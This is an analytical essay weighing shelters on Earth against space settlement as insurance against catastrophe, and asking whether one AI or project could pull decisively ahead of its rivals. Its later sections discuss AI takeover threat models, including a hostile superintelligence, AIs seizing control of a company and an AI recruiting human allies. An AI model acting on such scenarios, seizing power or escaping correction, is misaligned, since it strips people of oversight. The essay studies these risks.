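In the discussion on Arbital, Paul Crowley proposed a stricter test for space settlements, asking whether a self-sustaining colony would protect humanity much better than an equally well-funded system of shelters on Earth. Researchers have designed quite a few such shelters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* sets the standard at "surface independence", meaning that the people inside need nothing from the Earth's surface. A refuge could meet this standard underground, underwater or in space. The institute expects space to be very expensive, but suggests cutting the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

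Some cheaper designs deal with a single threat. *Last Line of Defense* describes a plastic bubble for people sheltering from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Pumps would push filtered air into the bubble, so any leak would blow outwards. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose refitting retired nuclear submarines. They calculate that removing the 24 missiles from an American Ohio-class submarine would make room for five years of supplies for its crew of 155. Nick D and Rob S imagine a huge sealed building with homes for 4,000 families.

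Musk's proposed city on Mars is at the other end of the scale. Musk counts uncontrolled AI among the main threats to humanity, along with natural disasters and world war, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). In 2024 he estimated that a city able to grow by itself would need at least a million tons of equipment, as NDTV's *Over $1000 Trillion* reported.

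| Refuge | Rough cost | People protected | Most useful against | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble with filtered air | Under $10,000 per person per year, for materials | Any number | Airborne microbes | *Last Line of Defense* |
| Retired submarine | $100 million to $1 billion | 100 to 300 | Pandemics, radioactive fallout | Turchin and Green |
| Sealed building | About $1 billion, before food and energy systems | About 16,000 | Pandemics, fallout, climate disasters | Nick D and Rob S |
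| City on Mars | $1 trillion if rockets improve a thousandfold, over $1,000 trillion if they don't | About a million | Disasters confined to Earth, including large asteroids | Musk, reported by NDTV |

For preventing extinction, the price that matters is that of the smallest refuge that would work. A $1 billion submarine costs at most a thousandth as much as the Mars city, and submarines already exist. The city would cost less per person, however, if the optimistic figure is right. A trillion dollars for a million people is $1 million each, while a submarine with 300 people aboard costs more than $3 million each.

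Many refuges may be unnecessary even against the threats they suit. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) points out that a purpose-built refuge matters only if a disaster is bad enough to kill or cripple nearly everyone outside it, yet mild enough to spare the people inside. Most proposed disasters fall outside this range. Submarine crews, owners of private bunkers and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already serve as refuges of a kind. A refuge from a pandemic may not even need to be a sealed shelter. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study in which Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia both worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. In *Biodefense Shelters*, vaniver, who spent a weekend in 2022 with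 a group investigating shelters against much worse pandemics, called the project a "successful failure" because the group had examined the idea and found it to be of low value.

Beckstead puts runaway AI among the disasters he calls "overkill", because such a powerful enemy would have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green say the same of malicious superintelligence. But they also describe a lesser AI disaster that people in a submarine could outlast, in which a computer virus turns the world's cars, household robots and military drones against people. The attack would die down once the machines ran out of energy and could not build replacements.

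Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* concludes that settling other planets would not reduce the danger from rogue AI. Nick D and Rob S, however, think that shelters on Earth could survive anything a space colony could, except a rogue AI or a swarm of self-copying nanomachines. They don't explain why a rogue AI would stay on Earth, and Lankhof's view seems more plausible for a superintelligence. A space colony would add protection only against an AI that could search Earth's oceans and mountains but couldn't reach Mars. In Garrett's first scenario, where AI systems start a nuclear war, shelters on Earth would provide much of the same protection for far less money.

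A space settlement more reliably offers isolation that its residents can't casually give up. A commenter on Lankhof's essay imagined a network of bunkers that cost as much as a medium-sized country's economy and failed because one sleepy resident ordered a pizza from outside. Nobody on Mars could make that mistake, but rescue would be nearly impossible. During the two-year Biosphere 2 experiment in Arizona, in which eight people lived in a sealed greenhouse, oxygen fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent of the air, and some of them had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple sums. A support team outside, which a settlement on Mars would not have, pumped in more oxygen.

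Nick D and Rob S began their essay on opposite sides, one arguing for space colonies and the other for shelters on Earth. The advocate of colonies accepted that people should build shelters on Earth first, because they are cheaper and safer to test. The advocate of shelters conceded the debate because a government can close a shelter in any year when money is tight, whereas bringing thousands of colonists home would take years of funding and several votes.

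## The view that settlements in space add danger

The difficulty of bringing settlers home is an advantage only if settlements make humanity safer. Several writers think settlements would make the future more dangerous. They fear that remote groups would build AI less carefully, that one settlement might start a disaster that destroyed all the others, that settlements would go to war, or that competing settlers would waste the resources that make space valuable.

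### More builders and fewer police

Every settlement with its own computers and engineers is another place where somebody might build an unfriendly AI. If the risk depends on how many people work on AI, wherever they live, settlement would add little danger in its early stages, when most settlers are emigrants. Moving 10,000 engineers from Earth to Mars does not increase their number. Over many centuries, though, new worlds would give people room to multiply, and a population of a trillion would probably contain more AI builders than one of ten billion.

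Many places are also harder to police than one. Governments on Earth could in principle agree to delay a dangerous AI until researchers understood it, inspect one another's data centres and shut down anyone who cheated. But a project might go from harmless to superintelligent in the months an inspector would need to reach Mars, or in the years a report would take to arrive from even the nearest star.

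Without inspections, each settlement may rush to build its own AI because it fears the ones others are building. Suppose that Earth and a distant settlement are both close to building one. People on Earth think a careful AI from either place has an 80 per cent chance of being friendly. They give a hurried AI a 50 per cent chance if they build it themselves, but only 30 per cent if the settlers do. On these estimates, the chance of a friendly AI is 80 per cent if both sides take their time. If only the settlers hurry, they finish first and the chance is 30 per cent. If both hurry and are equally likely to win, it is 40 per cent. Earth therefore does better to hurry if it is sure the settlers are hurrying, although both sides would prefer that nobody did. Earth should still wait unless it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that the settlers are hurrying. A race isn't inevitable,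 but it is easier to become that suspicious when news arrives late and there are no inspectors.

In this argument, dispersal lowers the chance of a friendly AI. Bruylant's hope that a colony would build a safer AI also implies that dispersal changes the chance, but by raising it. The argument matters only if independent settlements exist before the first advanced AI does. If a friendly singleton came first, it could do the policing itself.

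### Chances that add up

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, accepts that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, none of which can spread through space. But Stone worries about *galactic existential risks*, events that could destroy the prospects of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Some, such as vacuum collapse, depend on speculative physics, while others would require only machines. For example, somebody might program a self-replicating probe to attack every planet that showed signs of technology, and its copies could do the same across the whole galaxy. A hostile superintelligence could build such probes or use any of the other dangers on Stone's list.

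For each danger, Stone guesses how likely it is to be possible at all, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it. The guesses are 100 and 75 per cent for self-replicating machines, and 100 and 80 per cent for superintelligence. Stone acknowledges that these are one person's guesses. They also rely on the belief that attack will beat defence once technology is advanced enough, and Stone has found that most people who discuss the matter disagree.

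The main argument doesn't depend on those figures being right. Let *q* be the chance that one settlement starts a galactic disaster in a given century. If there are *n* settlements and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a million, the risk per century is about 0.01 per cent with 100 settlements and about 63 per cent with a million. Toby Ord has similarly argued that a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century from disasters that nobody can defend against.

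Having more independent settlements raises the chance that at least one will escape a local disaster, which is the argument for settling other worlds as backups, but it also raises the chance that one will eventually start a disaster that spreads to the rest.

The formula assumes that *q* stays constant, but it might change. If each settlement's risk began at one in a million and halved every century, its total risk over all time would be only about two in a million. But a million such settlements would still have about an 86 per cent chance of a galactic disaster between them. Growing wiser would have to reduce the risk a great deal, and early, to offset the number of settlements.

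A commenter on Stone's essay argued that the problem would never arise, because by the time people live around other stars, somebody will almost certainly have built a superintelligence that controls the settlements well enough to stop anyone from starting a disaster. Stone replied that the first ship might leave before a superintelligence exists, and that its passengers' descendants might refuse to be governed by an AI. The commenter's order of events seems more likely. Stone's essay cites a median forecast of 2248 for an interstellar mission, from the prediction site Metaculus, and AI is improving much faster than starships are. Stone also concedes that a later, faster ship could probably catch up with the first one.

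Stone suspects, however, that a friendly superintelligence in one star system could not save its people from a hostile AI built elsewhere, especially if the hostile AI did not care about its own survival. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing a galactic disaster is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale, and an AI built for that purpose might be willing to destroy itself along with everyone else. If Stone is right, a friendly AI has to prevent its rivals from ever being built, and a single unwatched settlement endangers all the others.

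Stone has since looked for ways to avoid this conclusion. The danger requires actors that are powerful enough to start a galactic disaster, divergent enough to go their own way, and abundant enough that one of them will eventually do it. Removing any of these features would remove most of the danger:

- A limit on how much matter and energy anyone could own would make actors less powerful. It might prevent disasters that take vast amounts of energy, but it wouldn't stop somebody from releasing one self-replicating probe.
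- Putting the same AI in charge of every star system would make actors less divergent. Since the copies would all behave in roughly the same way, a million systems would carry little more risk than one. Advanced civilisations might also come to agree about ethics without anyone making them.
- Sending out robots to gather resources, while everyone stayed at home or lived in virtual worlds, would keep independent actors scarce.

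There may also be a best number of settlements, large enough that some survive local disasters and small enough that all can be watched. Suppose each settlement independently has an even chance of suffering a local disaster and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a galactic one. Civilisation survives if at least one settlement escapes local disaster and none starts a galactic one. With n settlements, the probability of this is (1 − 0.5ⁿ) × 0.999ⁿ.

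| Settlements | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

With these invented figures, the best number of settlements is about nine. Nobody knows the real figures, but if galactic disasters are possible, the first few settlements probably add far more safety than the thousandth. Someone could therefore support a city on Mars but oppose settling the whole galaxy.

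### War between settlements

Settlements could endanger one another even if nobody wanted to destroy the galaxy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns of wars between worlds. His book *Dark Skies* inspired Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) to write the paper *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). Torres explained the argument to a wider audience in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018).

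Torres expects people on different worlds to become different species, partly through natural selection but mainly by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. Some might eventually doubt that the others were conscious, and few people feel any duty to spare something they believe cannot suffer. Settlements that distrusted one another would build weapons as a precaution, and their neighbours, unable to tell whether the weapons were for defence, would do the same. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

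Within a country, the usual remedy is a government strong enough to keep order, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres thinks space is too big for such a government to respond to attacks in time. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take more than 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a fairly close star. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either, because with billions of species, the victims of an attack might never find out whom to retaliate against. A settlement that feared its neighbours might then strike first. Torres concludes that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable", in a passage quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

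This argument depends on police having to travel from a distant headquarters. An AI singleton could avoid the journey by leaving a copy of itself in every settlement from the start, as long as the copies kept agreeing with one another.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's paper the best argument against settling space but finds it unpersuasive. He says aggression is a product of natural selection, and beings who copy and redesign themselves would leave it behind. This doesn't really answer Torres, because fear and uncertainty are enough to create a security dilemma. An AI with no evolved instincts might still conclude that a rival threatened its goals.

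Ćirković's objection that Torres treats all space settlement alike is stronger. Messages between Earth and Mars would be delayed by only minutes, which is trivial. Between neighbouring stars the delay would be years, comparable to the delays that ancient empires coped with, particularly if people come to live much longer. Settlements would be as isolated as Torres imagines only if they were thousands of light years apart, so Torres's argument is weakest for Mars, which people would have to settle first.

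He also objects to Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, a weapon would have to release at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. The stars would then take tens of millions of years to disperse, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare. But an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars. Stone's self-replicating probes would need far less energy, because they would attack only inhabited planets and gather their materials on the way.

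Ćirković sees little motive for war, because he thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and plunder would be pointless in a galaxy with billions of unclaimed stars. He expects that fanatics might try to spread their beliefs, but says it would take fewer resources to transmit them by radio or as self-reproducing software than to send an army. This may be reassuring about wars of religion, as he intends, but it is less reassuring about AI, because many people fear that a hostile program would copy itself from one settlement to another.

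Ćirković's last objection is that if other intelligent species exist, some will settle the galaxy whatever humans decide, and humans who stayed on Earth would be an easy target for any aggressive species. Stone's argument has the same problem, because people cannot limit the number of dangerous actors if some of them aren't human.

### A first strike on Mars

Forrest Landry thinks even a single colony on Mars would lead to war. According to the passage reproduced in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, slow communication would make the two planets' cultures drift apart, and then their technologies. Eventually neither side could keep track of the other's weapons. Each side would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, and one of them would "for sure" attack first.

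The "for sure" is hard to defend. Readers pointed out that news from Mars takes less than half an hour to arrive, so a spy's report would be delayed only that much compared with one from a rival country on Earth. Britain and Australia were long separated by months of sea travel without going to war. People could travel between the planets to work or study, and some could be weapons inspectors. If there were also settlements on the Moon or around Jupiter, an attacker would have to worry about how they would respond. Landry replied that technology makes cultures change much faster than they did under the British Empire, and that the differences would become huge over hundreds or thousands of years. That is possible but far from certain.

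Readers also disagreed about whether a surprise attack could work. One said an approaching fleet would be visible for days or even months. Another replied that one ship could launch thousands of nuclear bombs and thousands of decoys from a distance, and could release a deadly virus two days earlier so that people would carry it into their shelters.

A planet has reason to strike first only if striking is safer than waiting. For example, it should wait if waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed and attacking carries a 30 per cent chance, because the enemy may still be able to hit back. During the Cold War, both sides hid missiles in submarines so that an attacker would still risk retaliation. *Colder Wars* argues that mutual deterrence of this kind won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Nautilus has also published a more hopeful view, that space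 habitats are so fragile that war would do everyone more harm than good. A hole in the dome of a Martian colony could kill thousands of people, so the colonists would be foolish to start a war. But a colony that could not survive a first strike could not retaliate either, so its enemies would have less to fear from attacking it.

### Racing for the stars

Even if settlements never fought, they might use up most of the resources they came for. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who spread from star to star by launching "seeds", small craft that can grow into new colonies. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. He also assumes that settlers want different things, so some might spend their star's resources on long and happy lives and others on launching faster seeds. Those who launch faster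 seeds will reach the next star first, and the same will be true of any descendants who share their priorities. After enough generations, everybody at the frontier descends from people who put speed above everything else.

Hanson shows that colonies at the frontier would have little to spare. Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds and one in every *A* survives the journey, so *N*/*A* new colonies result. If that number were more than one, the colony could launch slightly sooner or aim slightly farther, and its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Competition therefore pushes the frontier to the speed at which *N*/*A* is exactly one and all the other seeds are lost.

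Colonists would devote almost any amount of resources to improving a seed's odds of surviving the trip. If one seed in a trillion survived, a design that halved the rate of loss per light year would have the same effect as halving the distance. It would raise the survival rate to one in a million, the square root of the original rate, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind the frontier would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build anything that lasts.

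In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson suggests that such a life would have few luxuries, although the colonists could still find value and happiness in it. He claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. One assumption is that a settlement can usually defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. He and Stone therefore disagree about conquest between settlements, though both expect trouble. Even if easy defence is a reason to dismiss Torres's argument, it doesn't answer Hanson's, because his colonists waste the galaxy's resources without invading each other.

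Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent this race. *The Future of Human Evolution* explains why ordinary property rights might not be enough. Suppose some beings care about art, friendship and play, while others care only about multiplying. Good laws might stop the multipliers from robbing anyone, but the multipliers would still reach unclaimed space first. The others might survive in the same numbers but own a shrinking share of all resources. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the resources taken by the multipliers could have supported many good lives. He thinks avoiding it would take coordination across all of society.

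That coordination would have to begin early. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, a richer and faster expedition can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, they become increasingly hard to catch. In a 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson estimated that the cost of catching them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

The race might be less wasteful than he suggests. *Space races* notes that his settlers make short hops, which gives competition many generations to act on. If ships could cross enormous distances in one flight, there would be only a few generations, and people who valued speed above all else would have less time to take over. Settlers who cared about good lives could also race first and enjoy themselves later, although whatever they had burned on the way would be gone.

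### Authority before expansion

One remedy for many of these dangers is to set up some authority before anyone leaves for the stars. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, argues that we have an obligation to begin work on governing space settlement, but doubts that this governance will be ready in time. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), argues against starting any colonisation that we couldn't reverse, such as self-replicating probes or independent colonies able to found further colonies, until somebody has demonstrated reliable ways to limit suffering.

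Bostrom's solution is a singleton, and Stone's is very close to one. Stone thinks the authority would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also need to know every way of causing a galactic disaster, watch for anyone attempting one, and be able to stop them. Stone remarks that this more or less describes God, and suspects that only a superintelligence could do all this.

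People who hold this view can agree with much of the case that the first advanced AI would determine the outcome everywhere, and they might even hope that it does, if it is friendly. But they think the order matters a great deal. A thousand settlements may be perfectly safe if they are founded after a friendly singleton forms, but if they are founded earlier, the singleton may never catch up with all of them.

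The risk is a tyranny with no outsiders to correct it, which settlers would take wherever they went. Stone admits that the proposal has "very authoritarian vibes". Ćirković is much harsher about Torres's willingness to give up some freedoms for the sake of peace. He says that most of the diversity Torres fears would develop on Earth anyway, so the same reasoning would justify repression here. He argues that the worst atrocities in history, from wars of religion to Stalin's purges, came from attempts to impose uniformity. In a footnote, he adds that every realistic singleton might be repugnant for the same reason.

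How much risk of tyranny to accept depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the authority would become a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. That risk is well worth taking if Stone is right that a galaxy of independent settlements is almost certain to destroy itself, but far too high if Ćirković is right that interstellar wars would be rare.

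Waiting would give people more time to find out who is right. Stone favours a *long reflection*, a period for humanity to work out what it values before expanding. By Ord's figures, a delay of a thousand years would put about 3,000 galaxies permanently out of reach, a tiny fraction of the billions available. The larger drawback is that everyone would remain exposed to disasters on Earth in the meantime, though a few settlements within the solar system could reduce that risk without starting a race to settle other star systems.

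Stone believes that a civilisation locked into vast, permanent suffering would be worse than a destroyed one. Stone therefore suggests that the authority might include a back door that would let somebody start a galactic disaster if the authority failed to prevent such suffering. People who wanted to destroy the galaxy for worse reasons could also use the back door.

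## Whether one AI would pull decisively ahead of its rivals on Earth

A friendly singleton might keep the peace between settlements, and an unfriendly one might overrun them, but either could arise only if one AI got far ahead of all the others. The first advanced AI will have competitors, because companies in the United States and China are already working hard to build one. How far ahead it could get depends on the size of its initial lead, how fast AI improves once AI is doing the research, how easily others can copy it, and what rival governments do when they notice.

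### AI that improves AI

Most people who expect a runaway lead expect it because AI could do AI research. A better AI would be a better researcher, and could build a still better AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this an *intelligence recursion*. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and owners who make 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the owners would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

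Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple formula for the process, which *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system cleverer, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. The *crossover* is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it.

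He works through a case in which progress gets easier as the system improves, and in which the researchers' effort alone would double its ability every 18 months. If *I* is the system's ability, measured so that *I* = 1 at the crossover, then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*(1 + *I*)

where *c* is about 0.0385 per month. The 1 in brackets stands for the researchers' effort and the *I* beside it for the system's own. After the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within about 18.

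On this curve, a small lead soon becomes a huge one. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold since its crossover, a rival one month behind has improved about 25-fold, and a rival six months behind has improved almost fourfold.

But this result depends heavily on assuming that progress gets easier. If the AI did all the research and the difficulty of progress stayed constant, growth would be exponential and the leader would stay ahead by the same multiple. If the difficulty instead rose in proportion to the AI's ability, growth would be linear and the leader's relative advantage would shrink. Bostrom thinks a quick takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he admits that nobody knows much about how the difficulty would change.

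He gives reasons why progress might be easy around the human level. Enough computers might already exist to run huge numbers of copies, and a system that had just learned to read well could absorb a large library in a few weeks. Today's models learned from much of the internet before they could do research, so reading can no longer produce such a sudden jump.

Bostrom divides takeoffs into fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. Whether there is a single winner depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the first project and the next. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the American project. With the same four-year gap in AI, a rival would not have started its takeoff when the leader finished a one-year takeoff, but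 it would overlap with the leader for most of a forty-year one.

Rivals can narrow the gap by copying the leader, but perhaps only if they are not too far behind. Bostrom compares them to racing cyclists, who can shelter from the wind behind the leader but lose that shelter if they fall too far back.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the *dominance doctrine*, the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its proponents expect that once AI does nearly all AI research, whoever has the best AI will also have the best researchers, so any lead can only grow.

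### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson's main objection is that, to pull decisively ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. He thinks intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, and that a system becomes more intelligent through many small improvements to them. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who had heard that it was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a single blacksmith forging it. Hanson expects superintelligence to require just as many scattered inventions.

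He doesn't think feedback solves the problem. Better software makes it easier for everybody to write software, so unless the effect is much stronger inside the project than outside it, the project doesn't gain on its rivals. It could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the money it could have made by selling them.

Events since then have supported only part of this. Today's models acquired a wide range of skills from the same training process, without programmers writing separate software for each, so one better training method can improve many skills at once. But Hanson was right to doubt that a small team would do it alone. The leading projects cost billions of dollars and rely on chips, power stations and published research from many other organisations.

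The reading group led by Katja Grace considered a suggestion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that this would still leave it with only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another member, diegocaleiro, objected that the project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could steal resources or gain control of the right armies. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate a rich company's assets than that the company could rob the world and get away with it.

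Christiano allowed that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if AI research went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, but only if the change was quick and took others by surprise. He considered that unlikely, and thought clearer communication and better decision-making could make it even less likely.

He expects a more gradual takeoff, in which the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year before it grows by 3,000 per cent. By the time somebody builds an AI that could easily take over today's world, that AI will face many others that are only slightly weaker.

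Since a decisive advantage is relative, no fixed level of ability guarantees one. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that the gap between the leader and its rivals must also last long enough for the leader to use it. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb was not built until 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the Soviet Union. Wu adds that rivals have an easier task than the leader, since they only need to resist. On this view, crossing Yudkowsky's thresholds matters only if it opens a large gap.

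Gradual progress can still be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do them all. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. At that pace, a two-year lead would be enormous even if no AI ever made a sudden leap.

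### Keeping a lead in a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

He thinks that several times since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world. His example is the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months.

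The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a later example, the 1991 Gulf War, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost only 292 people. This is good evidence that such a lead can win a war, but weaker evidence that one country could defeat all the others, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced a large alliance.

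Kokotajlo also argued, against Hanson, that a project can pull ahead of each rival without making more discoveries than all of them combined. If every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, the project with the most secrets has the most to work with. The rest of the world may make far more discoveries in total, but if other projects also keep secrets, none of them can use everything.

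Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. But Kokotajlo thought a laboratory would leak less than a whole economy, and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. He had confused a lead measured in secrets with a lead measured in time. If a company has 30 secret discoveries and its closest rival gains access to 10 new ones a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival's progress then speeds up to 100 discoveries a year, the same 30 secrets give the company a lead of less than four months.

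Kokotajlo compares the AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader still gets slightly farther ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

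One reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the number of secrets after all. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model, in which case his correction would matter less. He also thought a takeover would probably still be possible if one company did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Christiano was less doubtful about countries than about companies, and agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if lobbying and political campaigns could give it control, perhaps after its own AIs had taken over the company. In the reading group, he also suggested that an AI could find human allies, as the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs and Incas did.

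### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others. Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If one is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Davidson thinks growth could then become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the rate is proportional to the size of the economy, output at time *t* is

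*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose *k* = 1 and the leader starts with 0.6 of world output, while the rest of the world forms a single economy with 0.4. The two sides neither trade nor copy each other.

| Time | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
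| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.11 | 93% |
| 1.66 | 150 | 1.19 | 99% |

At *t* = 1.67 the leader's output becomes infinite, while everyone else's has only tripled. No real economy could produce infinite output. Growth would slow as technology neared its limits, and the others could then catch up, unless the leader had already made its lead permanent, for example by claiming the resources of the solar system. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

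One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

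Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes specialised machines and skills from many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate them. Davidson imagines that this might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if output fell by the same proportion everywhere, the leader's share would not change, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also stop trading gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate better terms.

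He takes *technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's inventions to others, more seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Copying an AI can be even easier. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computation, and that graph alone helped others reproduce it. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own models on its answers.

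Trade would spread the technology further. An American superintelligence would need factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson gives the example of American AIs telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid this, but American companies would lose a great deal of money and might lose their customers to China.

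Researchers also spread ideas. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom notes that many prefer employers who let them publish, because it builds their reputation, and that they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. He warns that openness may make the race closer and so pressure developers to skip safety work that would slow them down. The spread of ideas therefore makes a single winner less likely, but it may also make the first advanced AI less likely to be friendly.

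The last of the four objections is that the first bloc would set a precedent for further splits. If 51 people out of 100 formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The objection is even weaker for an AI made up of copies that all have the same goal.

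Davidson tentatively concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether anyone will make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also attempt it.

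A single company would find it much harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To catch up in nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month. He originally estimated that doubling would take about a year, so the company would need almost nine years. He later added that doubling might be faster if AI software had already gone through a burst of rapid self-improvement.

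None of this is enough to produce a singleton. An alliance that produced 99 per cent of the world's output might still contain hundreds of AIs working for rival companies and governments. It would have a single decision-maker only if one of them gained control of the rest or the whole alliance came to act as a single agent.

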